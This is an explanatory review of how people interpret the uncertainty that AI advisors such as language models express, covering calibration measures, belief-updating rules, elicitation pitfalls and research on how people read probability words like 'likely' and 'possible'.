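# Do People Receive the Uncertainty an AI Advisor Means to Convey?

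## What has to happen for uncertainty to be received?

Uncertainty communication means telling someone both a claim and how sure you are of it. Doctors, lawyers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts do this all the time, sometimes with percentages and often with phrases such as "very unlikely" or "almost certain". Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give advice in many of the same fields, and they are often uncertain too. Here, the advisor is the person or machine giving the advice, and the listener is whoever reads or hears it.

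Much of the research on uncertainty in AI is about whether a model's probabilities are accurate. But an accurate probability helps listeners only if they end up with roughly the same one, and a lot has to go right for that to happen.

### One diagnosis, five stages

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, use the case of a doctor who reads a clinical note that a language model wrote. The model cannot settle the diagnosis, so the note contains the sentence "I estimate that the correct diagnosis is Condition A with 60% confidence". The doctor then has to choose a treatment. Between the model's computation and that choice there are five stages:

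1. Internal confidence: the probability the model assigns to its own answer.
2. Stated probability: the probability the message should convey, in figures or in words.
3. Interpreted probability: the probability the doctor thinks the model meant.
4. Adopted belief: the doctor's own probability for Condition A after taking the note into account.
5. Action: a treatment, a further test, or nothing.

Band and colleagues combine interpretation and adopted belief into one "reader function", which takes a question and a text and returns a forecast. This is convenient for training a model but less so for finding out what went wrong, because a doctor who misreads 60% needs a different remedy from one who reads it correctly and disagrees.

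A language model's internal confidence can be measured in several ways. The model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to sum to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own proposed answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Another method is to have the model answer many times and count how often a claim appears. Confidence measured in any of these ways can be misplaced. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated samples can agree because they share an error. For example, a model that has learned the wrong diagnosis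 may repeat it in nearly every sample.

Even if a model's internal confidence is accurate, the model may not convey it. Steyvers and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a person who has read its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. People in their experiments did tend to overestimate the models' accuracy. If an explanation gives only the answer and some reasons, it contains no uncertainty for the listener to receive. Product rules can also make the expressed uncertainty less precise. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for uncertainty in conversational language, without percentages unless a user or developer requests them. For a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, the sample phrases include "I think" and "It might be". Under that rule, our doctor might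 read "I think it is Condition A" whether the model's confidence was 60% or 75%.

The doctor then has to turn the sentence back into a probability. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent learned that his fellow intelligence analysts meant very different odds by "serious possibility". Medicine has its own conventions. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists gave their answers on a slider where "possible" covered 50% to 70% and "unlikely" covered 30% to 50%. Someone who uses "possible" for anything that isn't ruled out could mean a much lower probability. A number leaves less room for error, but the doctor still has to understand that the 60% refers to the diagnosis and not to the chance that the treatment works. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that numerical confidence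 can improve people's performance and still be hard for them to interpret and act on.

The doctor must then form their own belief, and can get it wrong even if they read the model's uncertainty perfectly. They may give the model too little or too much weight, or count the same evidence twice.

Finally, the doctor has to decide whether to treat. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the doctor treats if the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing Condition A is four times as bad as treating it needlessly, the doctor should treat at any probability above 20%, so misreading the model's 60% as 90% doesn't change the decision. If the treatment is harsh and needless treatment is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 80%, and the same misreading leads the doctor to give a treatment that the evidence did not justify.

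A correct action is weak evidence that a person received the advisor's message. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI's suggested moves on a board. Decision quality was statistically indistinguishable between a condition with hedged advice and one with a visible board, but people rated the advisor's confidence 24.9 points lower in the hedged condition.

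### A calibrated advisor with a miscalibrated listener

An advisor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 diagnoses, it is calibrated at that level when 70 of them turn out to be right and 30 wrong.

Suppose the model uses "probably" for each of these 100 claims, and the doctor takes "probably" to mean 90%. The model is as well calibrated as before, but the doctor, who accepts each claim with 90% confidence, expects 10 of them to be wrong when 30 are.

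A listener can also be calibrated when the advisor is not. If an overconfident model states 90% and is right 70% of the time, a listener who has learned to subtract 20 points will be calibrated. The advisor's calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the listener's. This is why Band and colleagues define calibration by the reader's forecasts. They call a model "linguistically calibrated" with respect to a particular reader when that reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading its text, so the same note can meet the standard for one doctor but not for another.

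A calibrated listener can still lose discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model gave 90% to 50 of the diagnoses and 50% to the other 50, and was right on 45 of the first group and 25 of the second, or 70 out of 100. A doctor who hears every hedge as "about 70%" is calibrated over the whole hundred but can't tell which 50 to double-check.

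### What an AI "intends to convey"

What an AI intends can refer to the number someone told the model to convey, the number the model states, or its internal confidence. A tester can write down or measure each of these without making any claim about the model's mind.

In a single exchange, the confidence a model is meant to convey can differ from the confidence it states, the probability it assigns, and the confidence its reader takes it to have stated. Suppose a tester instructs a model to convey a 70% chance of Condition A. The model writes "I am 90% sure", but its token probabilities correspond to a 55% chance of that diagnosis. A doctor reads the message and correctly reports that the model said 90%.

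| "Intended" means | Reference number | Doctor's reading minus reference | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number the model was told to convey | 70% | +20 points | in the wording of the message |
| the number the model stated | 90% | 0 | nowhere |
| the model's internal confidence | 55% | +35 points | in the mismatch between statement and internal confidence |

The doctor did the same thing in every row. Whether communication failed, and by how much, depends entirely on the choice of reference.

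The assigned number is useful in a laboratory test because the tester knows it exactly, even when the message contains only words. It doesn't show whether the model's own probabilities can be trusted. When the message includes a number, that stated number is the natural reference, and the interpretation gap is the interpreted probability minus the stated probability. A message such as "I think it is Condition A" contains no number, so someone has to take one from an agreed list of word meanings or from the instruction the model was following.

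Internal confidence is probably what most people care about in an advisor they rely on, and it is the hardest of these to measure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that different confidence signals from the same model are not interchangeable. Even for one fixed answer, equivalent wordings of the confidence question could shift the score enough to change a decision based on a threshold. The 35 points in the table might therefore be 20 under another method, so a result of this kind means little unless the method is reported with it.

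Developers' rules also set different targets. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, asks it to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", so the reference is the model's internal confidence. A separate clause rules out trying to create false impressions in the user's mind, which concerns what the user comes to believe. If "conveying" covers only what goes into the message, a model that is 70% confident could honestly write "probably", leave the doctor 90% confident, and still comply with both clauses because it never tried to mislead anyone. OpenAI wants its models to mention doubts that would or should change what the user does, so its test is the effect on the user's actions.

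### Understanding 70% and believing 70%

Suppose the model writes "70%" and the doctor understands it exactly. A doctor who had no view of the case beforehand could reasonably adopt 70% as their own estimate, but one who has examined the patient should often arrive at a different number.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple rule, called Upco, for combining two credences, or degrees of belief, by multiplying their odds. A doctor whose own examination suggests a 20% chance of Condition A has odds of 1 to 4. The model's 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so the product is 7 to 12, or about 37%. A doctor who started at 50% would end at 70%, and one who started at 70% would rise to about 84%.

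All three doctors understood the message perfectly, so each has an interpretation gap of zero. An experimenter who asked only what they now believe would get 37%, 70% and 84%, and might well blame the differences on confusing wording.

The 84% is higher than either party's number, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy and argue is often right. They borrow a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently arrived at 96%. Averaging the two numbers would slightly lower the doctor's confidence, even though the colleague's answer is clearly further evidence for the dosage. Upco raises the doctor's confidence to about 99.9%. So comparing the two numbers isn't enough to tell whether advice supports or undercuts a listener's view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an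 experiment on belief updating with qualitative AI recommendations, similarly notes that what counts as a "contradiction" is subtler when the AI's advice is a precise probability.

The simple form of the rule assumes that the two parties have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut for full Bayesian updating, which would require the doctor to have views about every number the model might have stated. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a result that helps explain why the shortcut works. For opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If the model and the doctor both got to 70% by looking at the same X-ray, there is much less new evidence to add, so 84% is too high. Agarwal and colleagues found this error among professional radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities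 for chest X-rays. The radiologists treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, and they also gave the AI too little weight. Their probabilities moved toward the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

Experimenters should therefore ask participants both what they think the advisor meant and what they themselves now think. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes close to this by having participants rate, on five-point scales, their confidence in a language model's response and in their own final answer. Changing how finely the display broke down the model's uncertainty lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 in the baseline to 3.96 in the condition with the largest drop, but had no clear effect on their confidence in the model's response. These ratings don't quite measure an interpreted probability or an adopted belief, but collecting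 only one of them would have led to a different conclusion.

### What a human overseer has to go on

Human oversight of an AI often means deciding which outputs to check and which to overrule. The person deciding cannot see the model's internal confidence and has to rely on the probability they understood the AI to convey.

Suppose a doctor checks every diagnosis that seems less than 80% certain. The model writes "likely" for diagnoses at 70%, but the doctor takes the word to mean 85%. The doctor therefore checks none of them, and 30 in every hundred are wrong. If the doctor instead hears 60% when the model's confidence is 95%, the doctor wastes effort checking those diagnoses, and with a full clinic may not keep that up for long. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which studies medical questions about images, notes that a clinician has to verify each suggestion, and that a confident wrong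 one may introduce bias or take extra work to rule out. It proposes withholding suggestions below a confidence threshold, such as 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. The software then makes part of the decision, but the clinician still has to judge the suggestions that remain.

Some distortions matter less than others because the clinic can correct for them. If the doctor always hears probabilities as 15 points too high, the clinic can raise the checking threshold by 15 points, and the right cases will be checked. But if the doctor hears 50% and 90% as the same thing, no threshold can separate those cases.

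Overseers also take confidence from cues other than probabilities. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then see an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then revise if they wished. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The most important cases for oversight are those where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 of 25 times (92%) when they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but only 8 of 23 times (about 35%) when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so someone already half persuaded may have rated them generously. Still, the difference is large, and an overseer who saw "60%" printed next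 to such an answer would also be influenced by the citation.

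## How is the gap between message and belief measured?

After showing someone a message, an experimenter can ask "What probability did the advisor mean?" or "How likely do you think it is?" The answer to the first, the meaning question, is the interpreted probability, and the answer to the second, the belief question, is the adopted belief. Studies often ask only one, so comparing their numbers requires knowing which question each study asked.

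### The meaning question and the belief question

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) showed people sentences from American intelligence reports, including one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and asked what probability the writers meant by that phrase. This measured how readers interpreted the forecast rather than whether they believed it, so a reader who thought it far too gloomy could still answer 85%.

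Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong (2004), in *Intended Message Versus Message Received in Hypothetical Physician Risk Communications*, measured belief by asking participants to imagine being a patient whose doctor described their risk of cancer, and then to give their own estimate of that risk from 0 to 100. The answers covered nearly the whole scale in every scenario, and varied only slightly less when the doctor gave a figure. It seems unlikely that so many people misread a printed percentage. Overestimating the risk was associated with innumeracy, but also with suspecting that the doctor had understated the risk to spare the patient worry. Participants who suspected this may have understood the figure but not believed it.

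The meaning question also needs careful wording. Suppose a doctor says 20% and the patient suspects that the doctor privately thinks 40%. The patient would then give different answers to "What did the doctor tell you?" and "What does the doctor believe?" Wintle and colleagues asked what the writer intended to communicate. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked about the speaker's belief, for example how likely Sonia thinks rain is if she believes it is unlikely to rain today. The two questions have the same answer as long as the listener thinks the speaker is sincere.

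Researchers can also ask what a word means with no message around it. Wintle and colleagues did this in a separate part of their study ("To you, what does the probability phrase 'almost no chance' mean?"), and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) does it with language models as the readers. This is useful for defining words in general, but people may read the same word differently in a sentence about cancer.

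In the best-known study of language models and their users, Steyvers and colleagues asked the belief question. Participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The researchers interpreted these estimates as people's perception of the model's confidence, but the estimates also reflect what people already know. Someone who reads "I am sure that the answer is A" but knows that it's B should give a very low estimate, even if they understood how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues limited this problem by using questions that most participants couldn't answer themselves. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Because participants knew so little about the answers, their beliefs probably came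 mostly from the message, which would be less true of specialists.

### Measuring the gap in percentage points

The interpretation gap can be positive or negative. If an advisor states 70% and a listener takes it as 80%, the gap is +10 points. The average of the signed gaps over many listeners shows whether people tend to read the message too high or too low. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, shows how far off listeners are on average. The standard deviation of the gaps is the usual measure of how much listeners differ from one another.

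The mean gap between what an advisor states and what listeners believe can hide misunderstanding, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose an advisor states 70%, and five listeners read it as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The mean gap is 0, but the mean absolute gap is 12 percentage points. If the right policy is to act at 65% or more, all five should act, but the two who read it as 50% and 60% will not.

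The mean absolute gap can't stand alone either. Here are the same five listeners beside two other groups with the same mean absolute gap:

| How five listeners read "70%" | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap | Standard deviation | Below 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 2 of 5 |
| all 58 | −12 | 12 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| all 82 | +12 | 12 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

If an advisor's listeners all read its wording as 58 percent, the advisor can correct the error for everyone by choosing a stronger phrase. No single rewording would work for the group whose readings range from 50 to 90 percent. Raising every reading by 15 points would move the two doubters above the threshold but leave the top two listeners at or near certainty.

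The measured gap also depends on when readings are averaged. Belem and colleagues report a "mean absolute error" that averages a person's readings of a phrase before taking the distance from a reference value. A person who reads "likely" as 50% in one sentence and 90% in the next would score zero against a reference of 70%. The reference in their study is the average reading of other people, since nobody had assigned the phrases an intended number. Their score is therefore a useful measure of agreement with other readers, but those readers can all misread an advisor in the same way.

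The other score, proportional agreement, measures spread well. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person would give the same answer as you on a scale marked in steps of five points. Individual participants averaged 17.6%. Even someone who gave the most popular answer for every phrase would have matched only 27.6% of people.

Sometimes the intended message is a range. Wintle and colleagues asked participants for their lowest, best and highest estimates and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. In their worked example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a participant answers 1–15%. The two ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is about 53%. If the ranges don't touch, the score is negative. They also used the three estimates to draw membership functions, curves that show how well each probability fits a phrase.

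This measure can score a vague answer above a precise one that is well inside the official range. A participant who answers 10–12% scores only 2/15, or 13%, while one who answers 0–40% scores 15/40, or 38%. It therefore makes sense to report how many best estimates fell inside the official range, as Wintle and colleagues also did. Another drawback is that participants asked for three numbers sometimes gave them in an impossible order, such as a minimum above the maximum, and the researchers had to rearrange them.

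### Scoring listeners against the truth

All of these measures compare the listener with the advisor or with other listeners. Other measures compare the listener's belief with what turned out to be true.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts all the answers into bins by confidence, so that everything between 60% and 70%, say, goes together. For each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by how many answers are in each bin:

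ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that the listener was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A listener who is guessing gets 0.5, and one who is always more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones gets 1.

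Steyvers and colleagues compute both scores twice, once for the model's confidence in its answers and once for the listener's beliefs about those answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the listener's ECE and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

The calibration gap can be zero even when the listener's confidence is far from the model's. If a model is 80% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, and its listener is 60% confident in them, both have an ECE of 0.10. The calibration gap is then zero, although their confidence differs by 20 percentage points. Pooling people can also hide individual errors. Each participant in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments saw only 40 questions, too few for a reliable individual ECE, so they calculated it for the whole group. If one person is 80% confident in answers that are right 95% of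 the time, and another is 80% confident in answers that are right 65% of the time, their pooled answers look perfectly calibrated.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that a listener can get a perfect score without learning anything. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, the model gave 90% to one half and 50% to the other, and was right that often in each. A doctor who knows only the model's overall accuracy can say "70%" every time without reading any of the notes. All 100 answers go into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. The AUC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. A doctor who took the model's numbers at face value would also have an ECE of 0, but an AUC of 0.74.

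Band and colleagues make the same point about a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. They recommend a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Useful beliefs produce points along the diagonal, whereas the doctor who always says 70% produces a single point.

### A formal definition, and a score that can't be gamed

A user sends the model a query and reads the text it returns, z. Later the user faces a question, x, whose true answer is y, and makes a forecast f(x, z), which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Band and colleagues define the model as linguistically calibrated with respect to that user if f is calibrated over the joint distribution of questions, answers and texts.

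In the strictest version, "calibrated" applies to the whole forecast:

P(answer is y, given that f(x, z) = p) = p(y), for every answer y and every forecast p

Suppose some notes leave the doctor with a forecast of 60% for Condition A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Among all cases with this forecast, A must be the right diagnosis 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A weaker version of the standard covers only the diagnosis the doctor thinks most likely, so it requires only that A be right 60% of the time. The doctor could meet it even if C were the right diagnosis in 35% of these cases instead of the forecast 10%, which matters if C can be fatal overnight.

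The strict version guarantees that calibrated users can correctly estimate the average loss from each way of acting on their forecasts, as if they knew the true probabilities. If they then choose the action with the lowest expected loss, no other way of using those forecasts will do better.

But the doctor who always gives the base rate also meets this definition. Readers who learn only the overall frequency of each disease make calibrated forecasts, even though the doctor's notes are worthless to them. Calibration alone is therefore a poor training target, and Band and colleagues trained their model on a proper scoring rule instead.

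A proper scoring rule grades a forecast after the answer is known, in such a way that forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If you believe a claim is 70% likely and report q, your expected penalty is

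0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

If you believe an event is 70% likely and the penalty is the squared distance between your forecast and the outcome, your expected penalty is lowest when you report 70%. Reporting 90% raises it from 0.21 to 0.25. The distance has to be squared because, if the penalty were the plain distance, you would do best to report 100%.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true answer. Reversing the sign makes it a penalty, which is 0.36 for a forecaster who gave the true answer 70%, 4.6 for one who gave it 1%, and infinite for one who gave it 0%. The Brier penalty for a yes-or-no claim never exceeds 1.

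Here is how three doctors would do on the hundred diagnoses:

| The doctor's beliefs | ECE | AUC | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50%, as the model stated | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.51 |
| 70% for everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 100% when the model says 90%, and 70% when it says 50% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.195 | infinite |

The doctor who exaggerates has the worst calibration of the three, but a better Brier score than the doctor who says 70% every time. Distinguishing the two groups of diagnoses lowers the exaggerating doctor's Brier score by 0.040, while exaggerating raises it by only 0.025. The log score ranks the exaggerating doctor below the one who always says 70%, because five of the diagnoses the exaggerating doctor was certain of were wrong.

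Real listeners sometimes give 0% to claims that turn out to be true, and a single such answer makes the average log penalty infinite. Band and colleagues therefore used the log score for training, where they could control the simulated listener, and ECE for evaluation. For human listeners, the Brier score seems to be the better single measure, with ECE and AUC reported beside it to show what kind of mistakes people make.

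### Has the listener misread the message, or do they disagree?

None of these scores show whether a listener whose belief differs from the advisor's has misunderstood the advisor. To determine that, an experimenter needs to know what the listener believed before the message and what they should believe after it.

Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks the chance of Condition A is 30%, while the model says 70%. Half of such patients have the condition, and both the doctor and the model started from that base rate. Their evidence is independent, so we can multiply the odds using Easwaran and colleagues' rule from earlier, which gives 3/7 × 7/3 = 1. The correct posterior, the belief the doctor should hold after hearing the advice, is therefore 50%.

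Suppose the model expresses its 70% in words, and the doctor takes it to mean 62%. The doctor's odds are then 3/7 × 62/38, or about 0.70, which is a probability of about 41%.

The doctor's belief is now 41%, which is 29 points below the model's 70%. The doctor's own evidence justifies 20 of those points, and the misreading accounts for the other 9. If the doctor had reported 36%, the additional 5-point gap would come from giving the model too little weight.

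To separate these effects, the experimenter has to ask people for their probability before the message, their interpretation of the message, and their probability afterwards. The experimenter can't reliably infer the interpretation from the two probabilities, because the same misreading has different effects on people who started with different probabilities. A doctor who began at 95% should move to 97.8% after a message of 70%, but would move to 96.9% after misreading it as 62%. Nobody would notice this difference of less than one point in an experiment, even though the doctor misread the message by eight points.

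The calculation also depends on where the doctor's 30% came from. A stated probability is evidence only to the extent that it differs from what the advisor would have said without looking at the case. Easwaran and colleagues call this the break-even point. In their example, friends in Southern California, where it is sunny on 80% of days, each say there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday. They have told one another nothing new. The rule becomes

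new odds = listener's odds × advisor's odds ÷ break-even odds

With a break-even point of 50%, the last term is 1 and drops out, so a doctor at 30% who hears 70% should end up at 50%. Now suppose 30% is the share of such patients who have Condition A, the doctor hasn't examined the patient, and the model started from the same 30% before reading the test results. The break-even point is then 30%, and the formula gives 70%. The doctor should adopt the model's number because it reflects everything the doctor knows plus the test results. An experimenter who hasn't controlled what information each side has can't tell which answer is correct.

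The doctor's evidence and the model's are independent if, once we know whether the patient has the condition, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Without independence, multiplying the odds counts some evidence more than once. Easwaran and colleagues give an example in which one person is at 80% and two others are each at 60%. The two at 60% talk to each other and both move to 69%. If the first person then treats their opinions as independent, he or she moves to 95%, but the correct answer is 90%. Someone who asks two chatbots, one of which has already read the other's answer, could make the same mistake.

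One possible correction is to give an overlapping opinion less weight by raising its odds to a power below 1. If the model's opinion deserved half the weight of an independent one, our doctor at 30% should move only to about 40%. The doctor who misread the message ended up at almost the same belief, so a belief near 40% could reflect either misreading or sensible caution about shared evidence. Easwaran and colleagues say that the correct weight depends on the listener's views about the correlation, and leave open whether any simple formula exists.

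The rule can also fail when the advisor is estimating a chance. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and each puts the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is too high for either kind of coin. They should instead use the rule to combine their odds on which coin it is, then calculate the chance of heads from the result.

For these reasons, experimenters who want to compare people's beliefs with a correct posterior do best to build the case themselves. They can give the listener one piece of evidence and the advisor another, and tell the listener the base rate. With real medical or political questions, the correct posterior is much less certain, and the meaning question becomes more important.

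### Errors in the measurements themselves

People can also report their beliefs badly, and some of the resulting errors look just like communication failures.

Many people who say 50% mean that they have no idea. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know. People were more likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50% than when they had given any other answer. The "don't know" numbers were also less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained less information.

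If the person who answered 50% in the five-listener example had given up on estimating, only the other four answers (60, 70, 80 and 90%) would show how listeners read the message. Their mean gap is +5 points instead of 0, so a message that seemed unbiased would sound a little too confident. A "don't know" option beside the answer box is a simple way to catch this.

Prior knowledge can affect people's answers even when they are asked only what a message means. A person who reads that someone thinks it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru may find it hard to ignore the fact that it is. Belem and colleagues avoided this by using statements that nobody could check, such as a stranger's boss having two pets. When they switched to general-knowledge statements, people's agreement with the crowd fell by only 0.9 points.

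The language models of 2024 were much worse at judging a speaker's belief separately from whether the statement was true. Across six of the models that had matched people best, including GPT-4 and Gemini, the average reading of a phrase was 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For the word "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. A language model used as a simulated listener may therefore give its own estimate of how likely a claim is when asked for the speaker's.

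To keep readers' prior knowledge from affecting the beliefs they report, Steyvers and colleagues used hard questions, while Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew. Hard questions seem safer, since people can't easily disregard an answer they know, but the results may not carry over to users who know the subject.

People's answers can also shift toward the middle of the scale, and paying them for accuracy can make this worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed students on screen the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report it. The students' chance of winning $8 depended on their answer through a version of the Brier score, so their best strategy was to repeat the number they had been shown.

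When the students could see exactly how their answers affected their chances of winning, 41.5% of answers were wrong. When they knew only that an accurate answer gave them the best chance, 21.7% were wrong. Seeing the full details tempted students to hedge. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who says 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Saying 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. That trade looks attractive, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, because the average Brier penalty changes very little near the best answer.

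A listener who hedges in this way might understand the advisor's 90% correctly but report 80%. If everyone hedges like this, people will seem to underestimate strong statements and overestimate weak ones. The AUC would stay the same, since the order of the answers doesn't change, but the interpretation gap and the ECE would both be wrong. Even without the payoff details, about one answer in five was wrong in a task that only required people to repeat a number. So if 20% of listeners in an experiment misreport a plainly stated "70%", ordinary carelessness may be the only cause.

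*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the same researchers, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers. Still, dropping payment altogether is probably a mistake. The studies that Danz and colleagues cite in their 2022 paper find that paid reports are generally better than unpaid ones, and Steyvers and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, which gave them no financial reason to think carefully about any particular answer.

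A reasonable compromise is to pay participants using a proper scoring rule, tell them truthfully that their most accurate guess gives them the best chance of winning, and show the formula only to those who ask for it. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, one of the 60 participants asked to see it.

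## What do people take probability words to mean?

For more than half a century, researchers have asked people to turn words such as "likely" into percentages. Most have asked what the word means, usually without a surrounding message, so the answers show how people interpret the word before they know who is advising them or about what. Average answers are fairly stable from study to study, but individuals often disagree widely.

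### Averages and individuals

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies used different instructions and contexts. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly across studies, which suggested to Mosteller and Youtz that an official lexicon might work. Researchers still use these averages as a human benchmark. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, for example, compares language models with them.

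Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for modifiers. Adding "very" to a word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Adding a negative such as "un-" also halves that distance, but puts the word that far from the opposite end. If "likely" means 72%, it is 28 points from the top, so "very likely" should mean about 86% and "unlikely" about 14%.

The rule does quite well against later data. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies of the general public and got pooled averages of 84% for "very likely" and 18% for "unlikely". Their review also shows how much an average can hide:

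| Word | Pooled average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The individual ranges come from only four studies, and one careless participant can widen them. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026), a dataset from an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, leaves out the most extreme answers because some people may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Mistakes like this would also explain why the average reading of "impossible" was as high as 7% in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 21 studies.

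But slips can't explain most of the disagreement. Kucharski's account of the quiz, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance.

People agree more on how to rank probability words than on what percentages the words stand for. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different percentages. Agreement on order breaks down when the words are close in meaning. Nobody in Kucharski's quiz thought "almost no chance" was more probable than "will happen", but people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was stronger. So an advisor that uses only a few words with clearly different meanings can expect listeners to rank its claims correctly,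 but not to know how probable each one is.

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Strictly, anything that isn't impossible is possible, even if its chance is 1%. In conversation, the word often suggests something closer to an even chance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models put uncertainty into words, cites research in which "possible" covered 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

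### Do experts agree with one another?

Ott (2021), in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, asked 131 American-trained physicians to assign a probability to each of 27 words. Their average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The most common answer was 50%, so many physicians must have answered far below that. For 22 of the 27 words, fewer than 30% of the physicians gave the most common answer.

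Exact agreement is a harsh test, though, because it counts two physicians who read "often" as 70% and 75% as disagreeing, although they would hardly ever act differently. Ott also concludes that physicians misunderstand such words over 90% of the time, but the survey can't show this, because the words had no author who meant a particular number by them. The standard deviations are better evidence, and for a word like "possible" they are large enough to matter.

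*How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett et al., 1986) found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values to 12 expressions. This is compatible with the result above, because two physicians can read a word very differently even when the typical physician and the typical student read it much the same way.

### What does one person's "likely" cover?

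Asking for a single number also hides that one person may use "likely" for many probabilities. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) tested whether a membership function could capture this variation. The function scores how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

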